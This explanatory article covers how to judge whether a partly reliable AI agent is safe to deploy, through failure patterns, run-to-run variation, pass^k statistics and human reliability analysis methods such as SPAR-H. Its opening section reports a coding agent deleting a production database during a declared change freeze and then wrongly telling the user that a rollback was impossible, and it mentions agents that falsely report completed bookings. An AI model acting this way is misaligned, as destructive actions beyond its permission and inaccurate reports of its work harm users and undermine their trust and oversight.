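# When partly reliable AI is dangerous to deploy: measuring failure, context and acceptable risk

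## What partial reliability means and when it matters

An AI system is partly reliable when it succeeds at a task often enough that people want to use it, but fails often enough, or badly enough, for the failures to matter. Developers usually describe such a system by the share of test tasks it completes. That figure is useful for comparing systems but is a poor guide to whether a particular use is safe, because it leaves out what happens when the system fails.

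An incident from July 2025 illustrates the gap. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent from Replit, whose customers make software by describing what they want in ordinary language. Although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the deletion to 18 July. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

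When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback to an earlier state would not work. This was wrong, and Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data himself. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. The agent's messages attributed the deletion to "panicking" over empty query results, but that explanation is also generated text, as open to error as the claim about the rollback. Lemkin later said in heise online's *Artificial intelligence* that the data were real but the app was a demo, and that he lost about 100 hours of work.

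If someone had scored every request Lemkin made over those nine days, the deletion would have counted as one failure, the same as a misaligned button. The harm stayed moderate because a backup existed, which has nothing to do with how well the agent writes code.

Later incidents followed a similar course with larger losses. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, describes how PocketOS lost three months of customer data to a coding agent in nine seconds. Many people online blamed the founder, who had blamed the tools. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covers a case in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season. Stories like these cannot give a failure rate, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. But they do show how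 much the damage from one kind of mistake can vary with where it happens.

### Agents, benchmarks and runs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a browser, a database or a code editor. It usually contains a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Ordinary software called the harness gives the model instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results to it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stresses that a test of "an agent" tests the model and harness together. A company that moves the same model into a different harness therefore has a different system and cannot assume that the old failure rate still holds.

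A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a run is one attempt by a system at one task. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed, usually averaged over all the tasks in the benchmark. The same agent may succeed on 90% of its runs at one task and 50% at another, and the average does not show this difference.

Measured reliability also depends on the scoring rule. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked a flight when it hasn't, so Anthropic recommends checking the booking database for a reservation. Scoring rules can also count good results as failures, as happened in one flight-booking benchmark task when Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

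The same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, partly because of deliberate randomness. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it normally draws one piece at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely pieces. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely piece, so repeated runs should match.

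AI agents often give different results when they repeat the same task, even at temperature zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used that setting wherever the model allowed it and still saw results vary. They point to the way computers round numbers, which means that adding the same numbers in a different order can give a very slightly different sum. The order depends on how the hardware schedules its work and how many other users' requests it is processing. The small difference in the sum can change which word the model chooses. In a chatbot this may change the phrasing of a sentence, but an agent may use the word in a search query and get a different page, which then affects every later step.

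The computer an agent works on also affects its results. In Anthropic's own experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical tasks such as building an operating system's core from source code, scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. An agent that runs out of memory halfway through a task fails it, even if its plan was good.

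### Reliability, capability, consistency and safety

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. For an AI agent, the period is often most naturally measured in tasks. Any claim about reliability has to include the amount of use, because an agent that fails at one task in a thousand will probably complete ten tasks without failure but will fail about ten times in ten thousand.

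Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition applies to agents unchanged. It assumes agreement on what counts as failure, but an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. It assumes a known operational profile, meaning the mix of tasks and conditions the system meets in real use, and a general-purpose agent may meet almost anything. It also assumes fixed operating conditions, while the websites, data and software around an agent keep changing. These are fair objections to a general claim that a model is "99% reliable", but they are weaker against a claim about one job. A company that wants an agent to handle refund requests can use its written policy to determine which decisions are wrong, and last year's requests as a rough guide to next year's. That is enough to estimate the agent's reliability at that job, though the company will have to measure again when the policy or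 the customers change.

Writers on AI often use the word differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of tests for agents, equates reliability with consistent performance over time and across repetitions. Rabanser and colleagues use it to cover several qualities. *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of their work by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, compares an agent to a coworker. A reliable one gets the same thing right today and tomorrow, copes when conditions are poor, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can repair. When deciding whether to deploy a system, it helps to have separate words for these qualities, because a system can have one without another.

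**Capability** is what a system can do at its best, but a model that can answer a question may still not answer it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap by testing 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and 100% when they needed only one success in several attempts. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question, the five averaged 85.8%. The researchers built the test around questions that at least one of five leading models had already got wrong, so these figures do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use.

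According to Rabanser and colleagues, greater capability is guaranteed to close the gap only if the system never fails. Two agents that both complete 80% of their tasks can still differ in which tasks they fail, how predictably they fail, and what the consequences are.

**Consistency** is the degree to which repeated runs of the same task end the same way. A system can be consistently wrong. For example, a refund agent working from last year's policy, which allowed returns within 30 days instead of the current 60, would refuse every customer who writes on day 45, however often the request is repeated. Rabanser and colleagues give an example of a capable but inconsistent system, in which an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. The agent can reach the right decision, but whether it does so for a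 given customer depends on luck.

The agent that fails consistently is often easier to manage than the one that fails at random. Once its owner has found the error, they can add a rule that sends every request made between day 31 and day 60 to a person. No such rule would work for the agent that fails at random, because its owner can't tell in advance which requests it will get wrong. Consistency is not always desirable, however, since a brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas each time would be useless.

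**Safety** here means how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder or puts a file in the wrong place, which somebody fixes in seconds. The other has twice permanently deleted shared documents and once overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. Hardly any organisation would be indifferent between them, and many would take the first agent even if it failed more often.

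### One success rate in two jobs

In this example, two companies each give 1,000 refund requests a month to the same AI agent, which decides 90% of them correctly. At one company, the agent drafts a decision and a clerk approves or corrects it. At the other, the agent issues the refund or refusal itself. The clerk notices four out of five wrong drafts, and each wrong decision that takes effect costs $150. The figures are invented, but the same calculation works with any others.

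| In one month | Drafting for a clerk | Deciding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions by the agent | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions that the clerk corrects | 80 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions that take effect | 20 | 100 |
| Cost of the errors | $3,000 | $15,000 |

The agent is the same in both columns and would score the same on any benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They suggest that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants, despite the assistants' many mistakes, because a person read the code before it took effect.

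The first column depends heavily on the clerk. If she is busy, or has seen two hundred good drafts in a row, she may notice far fewer than four in five of the wrong ones, and the difference between the two columns shrinks. Checking also takes up her time, since she has to read the 900 correct drafts to find the 100 wrong ones. Some wrong decisions are also more likely to come to light than others. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses will probably complain, which gives the company a chance to correct the mistake, but a customer who receives money by mistake has little reason to write in.

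Industries that rely on skilled operators faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A technician in a nuclear plant's control room does almost everything correctly, but the plant's designers still have to know what follows from the occasional slip. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the branch of safety engineering that estimates how likely people are to make errors in a task and what makes those errors more likely. Its practitioners break a job into steps, estimate the probability of error for each, and adjust it for conditions such as time pressure or a confusing procedure. They can then add the result to a model of the whole plant, alongside the probabilities that pumps and valves fail. A general score for the operator would be of little use in such a model, because the importance of a slip depends on whether an alarm, a colleague or an automatic shutdown stops it, and on what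 happens if nothing does.

The danger of an AI system depends on how often people use it, how often it fails, how often a failure goes uncaught, and how much harm each uncaught failure does. In the simplest case, multiplying these four quantities gives the expected loss. A benchmark score helps estimate only the failure rate, and only to the extent that the test resembles the job. Heavy use can easily outweigh a low failure rate. If nobody checks the decisions, an agent that gets 99% of refund requests right but handles 10,000 a month lets through 100 wrong decisions, as many as an agent that gets 90% right and handles 1,000.

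Replit's response to the deletion mainly addressed the fourth. At the time, one database served both development and live use. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a separate development database. This change gives no reason to expect fewer destructive commands from the agent, but such a command now destroys test records. Replit also announced a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss an app without altering it, which removes some of the opportunities for failure. SaaStr welcomed both measures but doubted that the planning-only mode was a true code freeze.

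Multiplying the quantities can make an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% look tolerable on average. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as violating a separate, hard constraint.

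## How human reliability analysis estimates the chance of error

The owner of a nuclear plant needs to know how likely the operators are to make a mistake in an emergency that has never happened there. With no past cases to count, human reliability analysts build the estimate from error rates for ordinary tasks, such as reading a meter or turning a switch. A company whose agent handles a thousand refund requests a month can count the agent's wrong decisions directly.

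Human reliability analysis produces a human error probability (HEP), the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error in a defined task. If operators misread a dial three times in a thousand readings, the HEP is 0.003. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, puts the HEP for skilled actions at around 0.001 to 0.01. In this field, "error" means anything a person does or fails to do that makes the system less safe. The term doesn't imply blame, and analysts look for causes mainly in the situation.

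### From a failure to a probability

Suppose a plant loses its main supply of cooling water. A backup pump should start by itself, and if it doesn't, the operators must start it by hand. The analyst begins by defining the human failure event, meaning the specific human failure that matters to the plant. Here, the event is that the operators do not start the pump within 30 minutes. The definition includes the time limit because the same crew would have an easier job with two hours.

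The analyst then breaks the task into steps. The operators have to notice the alarm, realise that the automatic start has failed, find the right page of the procedure, pick the right switch from a row of similar ones and confirm that water is flowing. A careful breakdown takes a lot of work. For *Human reliability assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT*, Larouzee, Martin and Calmon (2023) studied how inspectors read radiographs of welds, images that can reveal cracks inside the metal. They spent two weeks observing at two nuclear plants, held twenty interviews and divided the reading of a radiograph into 31 sub-tasks. Boring notes that the field has no agreed standard for how finely to divide a task, which makes results from different methods hard to compare.

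Next, the analyst assigns a base human error probability (HEP), the chance of error under ordinary conditions. It may come from a table of similar tasks, from records or from expert judgment. The analyst then adjusts it for the working conditions, known as performance shaping factors. In most methods each condition has a multiplier, so a multiplier of 2 raises an HEP of 0.01 to 0.02.

Some errors never take effect because someone notices them in time. An operator who turns the wrong switch, or a supervisor, may see that no water is flowing. Swain and Guttmann (1980) treat the chance that an error goes undetected as a separate step in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, the draft of the field's founding manual. A supervisor is less likely to catch an error if they rely on the same misleading gauge as the operator. Analysts call this dependence,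 and they raise the probability of the second failure to allow for it.

The finished HEP goes into the model of the whole plant, called a probabilistic risk assessment. The model traces an accident through a series of branch points, and at each one a person or equipment either succeeds or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along one path gives the chance of that sequence of events, so the owner can compare the effects of a better pump and a better procedure in the same units. Swain and Guttmann's last two steps are to suggest changes to the system and repeat the analysis with those changes in place.

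### How the methods developed

Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories presented the first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in 1962. As Boring recounts, Swain's group spent the following years collecting data on human performance, mainly to support the reliable assembly of nuclear weapons. Swain then adapted the method to nuclear power for the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, a US government assessment of accident risks. After the meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made a refined version central to its work on plant safety. The THERP handbook reached its final form in 1983.

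An analyst who uses THERP matches each step of a job to an entry in the handbook's tables. For example, choosing a clearly labelled valve that stands apart from the others has an HEP of 0.001, and unclear labels raise this to 0.01. The HEP is 0.05 for a control that works the opposite way from what most people expect. THERP introduced most of the parts that later methods still use, including task analysis, performance shaping factors and dependence. It was also slow and required a lot of training, and an analyst whose task resembled nothing in the tables had to use an entry that fit poorly.

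In the 1980s J. C. Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which replaced the long tables with nine general types of task. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, describe how it works. The analyst picks the type that fits and goes through a list of 38 conditions that produce error, each with a multiplier between 1.02 and 17. For each condition, the analyst also judges how far it applies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The adjusted multiplier is

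(multiplier − 1) × share that applies + 1.

A condition with a multiplier of 11 that applies to an extent of 0.3 therefore raises the HEP fourfold. HEART made it possible to analyse tasks outside the nuclear industry, and Williams intended it at least as much for reducing errors as for predicting them. Nuclear specialists later found that it fitted some of their tasks badly and used newer data to produce their own version, the Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment.

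Erik Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), published in 1998, rests on his view that the context of the work, rather than chance, produces error. Earlier methods give each task its own error rate and adjust it for conditions. In the basic version of CREAM, the analyst at first ignores the details of the task and rates nine conditions, such as the available time, the time of day and the quality of collaboration in the crew. The numbers of helpful and harmful conditions determine a "control mode", which describes how much control people have over their situation. According to Larouzee and colleagues, the HEP is between 0.00005 and 0.01 in the best mode, "strategic", and between 0.1 and 1 in the worst, "scrambled". The "tactical" and "opportunistic" modes fall between these two.

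A weld that Larouzee and colleagues investigated makes Hollnagel's idea easier to accept. Over three inspections, five qualified people made six readings of the weld's radiographs, and none recorded a crack. In 2016, thirteen months after the last inspection, the plant found steam escaping from the weld. Specialists re-examined the radiographs and found a 70 mm line at the edge of the weld. CREAM's basic value for the probability of failing to make an observation is 0.007. If the line was visible every time and each reading independently had that chance of missing it, all six would miss it about once in eight trillion cases, so a shared cause is far more likely. One possible cause is that the inspection companies never asked the plant for the radiographs from the weld's manufacture, which would have helped the readers recognise a crack that had appeared since.

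CREAM still gives its results as probabilities, and the range for the strategic mode alone spans a factor of 200. Boring also objects to a sharp line between THERP and its successors, because the THERP handbook already covered context and thinking, though in less depth.

Staff at Idaho National Laboratory simplified THERP when they developed the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H) for the NRC, which first appeared in 1995. SPAR-H divides all human activity into two types, diagnosis and action, and covers nearly everything else with a short list of conditions. An analyst needs only to describe the circumstances instead of finding a matching task in a table.

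NRC staff published the most recent of these methods, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA), in 2020. Its main change is that the analyst calculates the base HEP from three conditions instead of looking it up by type of task. The conditions, which the staff regard as major causes of error, are whether the information is available and reliable, how complex the task is, and how familiar the situation is. Each problem the analyst finds has its own probability of failure, and the analyst calculates the chance that at least one of them causes a failure. Up to 17 other conditions then raise the result. Their effects add up instead of multiplying, so two conditions with weights of 2 and 5 raise the HEP sixfold (1 + 1 + 4), not tenfold. The analyst repeats the calculation for each way a person's thinking could fail and combines the results.

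Baweja and colleagues reviewed this design for the NRC and found no older method that separates basic causes from modifiers in the same way. They also simulated many combinations of conditions. Depending on the type of failure, between about 1% and nearly 50% of the combinations gave a calculated probability above 1.

### A SPAR-H calculation in full

An analyst using SPAR-H begins with a base human error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis or 0.001 for action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting conflicting readings to simply deciding to act. Action means carrying out the decision, for instance by pressing a button. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, tell analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out, because people in a control room rarely act without thinking. They also note that SPAR-H only estimates the probability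 of a failure event, which someone must already have identified and properly described.

The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) lists the multipliers below, which come from the worksheets in the 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883. "Nominal" means ordinary conditions, which leave the base HEP unchanged.

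| Factor | Multipliers for diagnosis and action |
|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: HEP = 1; barely adequate: 10; nominal: 1; extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme: 5; high: 2; nominal: 1 |
| Complexity | High: 5; moderate: 2; nominal: 1; obvious diagnosis: 0.1 (diagnosis only) |
| Experience and training | Low: 10 for diagnosis, 3 for action; nominal: 1; high: 0.5 |
| Procedures | Not available: 50; incomplete: 20; available but poor: 5; nominal: 1; organised by symptoms or as a diagnostic aid: 0.5 (diagnosis only) |
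| Ergonomics (displays and controls) | Missing or misleading: 50; poor: 10; nominal: 1; good: 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: HEP = 1; degraded: 5; nominal: 1 |
| Work processes | Poor: 2 for diagnosis, 5 for action; nominal: 1; good: 0.8 for diagnosis, 0.5 for action |

The one exception is that when a reactor is shut down or running at low power, the analyst may choose any value from 0.01 to 0.1 for a diagnosis with expansive time.

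In the cooling example, the operators must work out that the backup pump has not started. Unexpected alarms are sounding, so the analyst rates stress as high (× 2). The diagnosis is moderately complex (× 2) because it involves several readings, some of them ambiguous. A procedure exists, but the important step is buried deep in it, so the analyst rates it as available but poor (× 5). The other five factors are rated nominal because conditions are ordinary or the analyst knows too little to rate them otherwise.

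The multipliers combine to 2 × 2 × 5 = 20, and the simple product is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. A product like this can go above 1. An incomplete procedure (× 20) and a misleading display (× 50) would together give 10, which makes no sense as a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction. With N for the base HEP and P for the combined multiplier, it is

HEP = N × P / (N × (P − 1) + 1).

For the pump, this gives 0.2 / (0.01 × 19 + 1) = 0.2 / 1.19, or about 0.17. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) by P, instead of multiplying the probability. The probability stays below 1 however large the odds become. When N × P is small, the correction changes the result very little.

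The guidance on when to apply the correction has changed. Under the 2005 manual, the analyst applies it whenever three or more factors are worse than nominal, so the pump's HEP is 0.17. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012), in a shorter paper with the same title as their 2011 guidance, call for it when the product would exceed 1, which leaves the pump's HEP at 0.2. The difference is small here, but following the later rule literally can make a harder task appear safer. With high stress, moderate complexity and an incomplete procedure, the product is 0.8 and needs no correction. If the task becomes highly complex, the product rises to 2, and the correction lowers it to 0.67. The 2005 rule can produce a similar drop when a third factor becomes worse than nominal. Applying the formula every time would avoid both drops.

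The operators also have to turn the switch. If conditions for the action are nominal, its HEP is 0.001, so the chance of failing at either part is still about 0.17, and almost all of that risk comes from the thinking. SPAR-H also sets a lower limit on the final figure, but this doesn't affect a probability this high.

If the plant loses its main cooling once in ten years and the automatic start fails once in a hundred attempts, the chance that both happen and the operators don't step in is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.17 = 0.00017 a year, or about once in 6,000 years. A rewritten procedure would remove the multiplier of 5 and lower the HEP to 0.04, which would reduce the accident's frequency to about once in 25,000 years. Halving the automatic start's failure rate would only halve the risk, so on these figures the owner should start with the procedure.

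### Where the numbers come from

Boring and Blackman set out to trace the history of each figure in this calculation because the 2005 manual did not include it. Blackman was one of SPAR-H's developers, so their account is an insider's reconstruction, though a candid one.

The base HEP of 0.01 for diagnosis is the THERP value for a control-room crew that has 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. The 0.001 for action comes from the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, which used it for operating a switch by mistake, and from several similar entries in THERP. SPAR-H also uses THERP's stress multipliers for skilled workers, except for diagnosis under extreme stress, where it gives 0.05 instead of Swain's 0.25. Boring and Blackman explain that data on extreme stress are scarce, partly because subjecting people to it in an experiment would be unethical.

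THERP had no entry for complexity, so the developers used the number of alarms that sound at once as a stand-in. In THERP, an operator facing three alarms has an HEP of 0.001, which became the nominal level. The HEP is 0.002 for four alarms and 0.005 for six. The multiplier of 2 for a moderately complex diagnosis therefore comes from comparing the HEPs for three and four alarms, in tables that cover responding to alarms rather than working out what has gone wrong.

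SPAR-H matches THERP less closely on procedures. It uses a multiplier of 5 for procedures that are "available but poor", whereas the THERP entry that Boring and Blackman compare with this is three times the nominal value. With a multiplier of 3, the pump's HEP would be 0.11. The multiplier for having no procedure at all rose from 10 in the 1995 version to 50 in 2005.

Other multipliers are not based on measurements. In 1995 the developers gave an unfit operator a multiplier of 25 as a cautious guess, and they set the multiplier for poor teamwork at 10 because they thought it would do about as much harm as poor training. The values below 1, which lower the estimated chance of error when conditions are good, came from expert judgment. THERP had no formula for these reductions, and the developers say they kept them small to avoid overstating the benefit.

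The evidence behind THERP's tables was weaker than their later use might suggest. Swain and Guttmann drew on data from nuclear plants, simulators, other industries, military work and laboratory experiments, as well as on expert opinion. Decades later, Swain told Boring that he was disappointed at how little research had followed, and that the tables "were not written in stone". Julius Persensky, who led human factors research at the NRC, gave one reason for the shortage of research. The errors are so rare that studying them would take far more participants, or much longer sessions, than such experiments normally have.

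The rule for combining the multipliers is also open to doubt. Boring and Blackman concede that the factors may not actually multiply and may not be independent. Stress, for instance, often comes from a shortage of time or a bad procedure. Baweja and colleagues asked eight people who had developed or studied these methods about the rule. Most said that multiplying was a historical convention without a strong mathematical justification. All but one believed that the factors influence each other, although nearly all the methods treat them as separate. Experiments on combined conditions, such as heat and noise, mostly suggest that the effects add rather than multiply, but many tested only one or two conditions.

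In the pump example, adding the effects of the multipliers 2, 2 and 5, as IDHEAS-ECA does with its modifiers, gives a combined multiplier of 7 (1 + 1 + 1 + 4) and an HEP of 0.07 instead of 0.17.

### How well the estimates hold up

Careful analysts can reach quite different figures from the same facts. Whaley and colleagues admit that a poor procedure can be hard to distinguish from an incomplete one. If a second analyst decides that the pump procedure lacks necessary information, the procedure multiplier rises from 5 to 20 and the corrected HEP from 0.17 to 0.45. A third might conclude that the operators are under stress only because the procedure is so confusing. The 2011 guidance warns against counting one influence under two factors, so this analyst would leave stress at nominal and get an HEP of 0.1.

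In 2006 the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* reported that the field is often criticized because practitioners treat human performance inconsistently and because the methods rest on different assumptions that can lead to different results. The NRC responded with guidance on good practice and advice on matching the method to the question. For example, a method that derives the human error probability only from the time available is no use for finding out why people fail.

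In the 1990s Barry Kirwan and colleagues in Britain tested such predictions by asking practising analysts to estimate HEPs for tasks whose real error rates were on record. Each analyst used THERP, HEART or JHEDI, a quicker method from the British nuclear industry. Most estimates fell within a factor of ten of the recorded rate. That is better than guessing when true values run from one in ten to one in many thousands, but it is a wide margin for any single decision. For an estimate of 0.17, for example, the margin runs from 0.017 to certain failure.

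The International HRA Empirical Study had teams of analysts predict how control-room crews would handle simulated emergencies, then compared the predictions with the crews' performance in the Halden Reactor Project's simulator in Norway. The teams differed in their human error probabilities (HEPs) and in their reasons for expecting trouble. To separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst, a later study at a US plant had several teams apply the same method to the same events. It found that teams using the same method could still disagree substantially. Simulator studies are best at showing whether analysts can tell hard tasks from easy ones and explain the difficulty. They can't confirm an HEP of 0.001, because a small number of crews will almost never make an error that rare.

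These problems support the criticism that the figures are falsely precise. A result of 0.168 looks like a measurement, but it may combine a base rate for a different task, an estimated multiplier and an arithmetic rule that few of its users would defend. Once the figure is in a model of the whole plant, alongside failure rates from pump tests, readers can no longer see how uncertain it is.

Practitioners mostly accept these facts but still consider the method useful. Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their probabilities were good enough to judge the relative merits of different equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". Several developers who spoke to Baweja and colleagues wanted less emphasis on numbers. They took an HEP above 1 as a sign that the situation needed fixing, whatever the exact value. They added that many human errors contribute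 little to a plant's total risk, so a poor estimate of one of them does no harm, and that a risk model can calculate with a range of values instead of a single figure.

The pump example supports part of this defence. If the base HEP were really 0.001 instead of 0.01, the estimate would be wrong by nearly a factor of ten, but rewriting the procedure would still cut the chance of error to about a fifth. The options keep their order when an error affects them all equally, but an error in one multiplier can change it. If a poor procedure really raised the chance of failure by only 50%, rewriting it would remove a third of the errors, and doubling the reliability of the automatic start would be the better choice. So even a ranking needs multipliers that are roughly right relative to each other.

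The defence is weakest when somebody compares an HEP with a fixed limit. Suppose the plant's owner accepts a failure probability of up to 0.2 for this task. The task then passes at 0.17 or fails at 0.45, depending only on whether the analyst called the procedure poor or incomplete.

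## Measuring success that varies from run to run

A company can run an AI agent on the same task a hundred times in an afternoon and count the failures, but few published evaluations use repeated runs. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), researchers usually run the agent once on each task in a benchmark and report its success rate. Research papers, model announcements and public rankings all follow this practice, and they rarely include the number of runs.

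A draft testing guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because a single run can make an agent look much better or worse than it is.

### What one average leaves out

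The argument that this practice misleads a company choosing an agent has four steps:

1. Very different patterns of failure can produce the same average. An agent may fail at one kind of task every time, or at every kind of task now and then.
2. One run per task cannot show which pattern the agent has, because a single failure looks the same either way.
3. The right precautions depend on the pattern. A company can send one troublesome kind of task to a person, but if any task may fail, it has to check them all.
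4. The company therefore cannot choose its precautions from the average alone.

Suppose two agents handle ten equally common kinds of refund request. Agent A decides nine kinds correctly every time and always gets the tenth wrong. Agent B decides each kind correctly 90% of the time. In a test with one request of each kind, A scores nine out of ten and B averages nine. When the company repeats the test, A fails on the same request again, while B may fail on different ones.

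Three measures distinguish the two agents. **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and **pass^k** is the probability that all k runs succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and the runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. **Outcome consistency**, which Rabanser and colleagues use, is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at the task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Researchers calculate each measure separately for each task, then average the results.

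| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| pass@8 | 0.90 | nearly 1 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

B's outcome consistency of 0.64 means that two runs of the same task end the same way 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The measure rescales this agreement so that 50%, the level expected from a coin toss, becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score means little without the success rate.

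pass^k is easy to misread. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, a framework from PayPal for testing agents on simulated customers, describe pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. This is true only if all eight bring the same request. If each user brings one of the ten kinds at random, the chance that all eight get the right decision is 0.43 for both agents.

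The argument is weakest where it assumes the company will act on the pattern. With an even mix of requests, both agents make 100 wrong decisions per 1,000, and a company that neither sorts nor checks requests loses the same amount with either. The pattern matters once the company can route requests or the mix changes. If the tenth kind grows from 10% to 20% of all requests, A's failure rate doubles while B's stays the same.

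### Estimating the measures from a few runs

Nobody knows an agent's true success probability on a task, so researchers estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeeded, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

where "n choose k" is the number of different sets of k runs that one can pick from n. The second formula gives the share of those sets in which every run succeeded.

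Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to pick eight runs from ten, and only one consists entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Agarwal and colleagues use this example to show how far an agent that "works in a demo" may be from working in production. A simpler method, raising the observed success rate to the eighth power, gives 16.8%, more than seven times as much.

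Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* why the two methods disagree. The standard formula is unbiased, which means its average over many repeated tests equals the true value. The simpler method overestimates the true value on average, because a lucky test raises the result more than an equally unlucky test lowers it. If the agent's true success probability is 0.8, its true pass^8 is 16.8%, but the simpler method applied to ten runs gives about 29% on average.

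An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one test. With ten runs, the standard formula for pass^8 can only give 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. An agent whose true value is 16.8% will get 0% or 100% in about 43% of such tests. An estimate of 2.2% is therefore weak evidence about a single task, although these errors tend to cancel out in an average over hundreds of tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues' results for a customer-support agent show the same sensitivity. The agent checked refund eligibility 16 times for each of several simulated personalities. Its success rate ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, while pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. The low and high ends of these ranges correspond to 14 and 15 successes in 16 runs, so one extra failure cut pass^8 by more than half.

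Measuring with few runs also overestimates outcome consistency. Agent B's true value is 0.64, but five runs per task give 0.71 on average. The expected result after K runs is the true value plus (1 − true value)/K, so an agent that succeeds exactly half the time averages 0.2 after five runs instead of 0. Researchers can remove this bias by replacing the measured value C with (K × C − 1)/(K − 1).

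The formula has also changed. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation in an earlier version of their paper. *Methodology*, a Princeton University web page about the same project, has a different formula, which gives 0 to any task with mixed results. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0 by that formula and 0.36 by the one in the paper.

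### How much a score moves between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much luck affects published scores by running coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. They tested all twelve combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. Each combination attempted the full benchmark ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. The best and worst scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points may be luck when each agent is tested only once.

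They also calculated that, with typical variation, researchers need about nine full runs of the benchmark per agent to detect an improvement of two points, and 36 to detect one point. That many runs gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% risk of a false alarm. All three models had openly available weights and were weaker than today's best systems, so the exact ranges may not apply to those systems.

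An agent's average score can be steady even when its results on individual tasks are not. If agent B attempted the same 500 tasks repeatedly, it would fail on a different set each time, but its score would typically move by only about 1.3 points because lucky successes and unlucky failures largely cancel out. Seeing the variation requires comparing the results for each task across runs.

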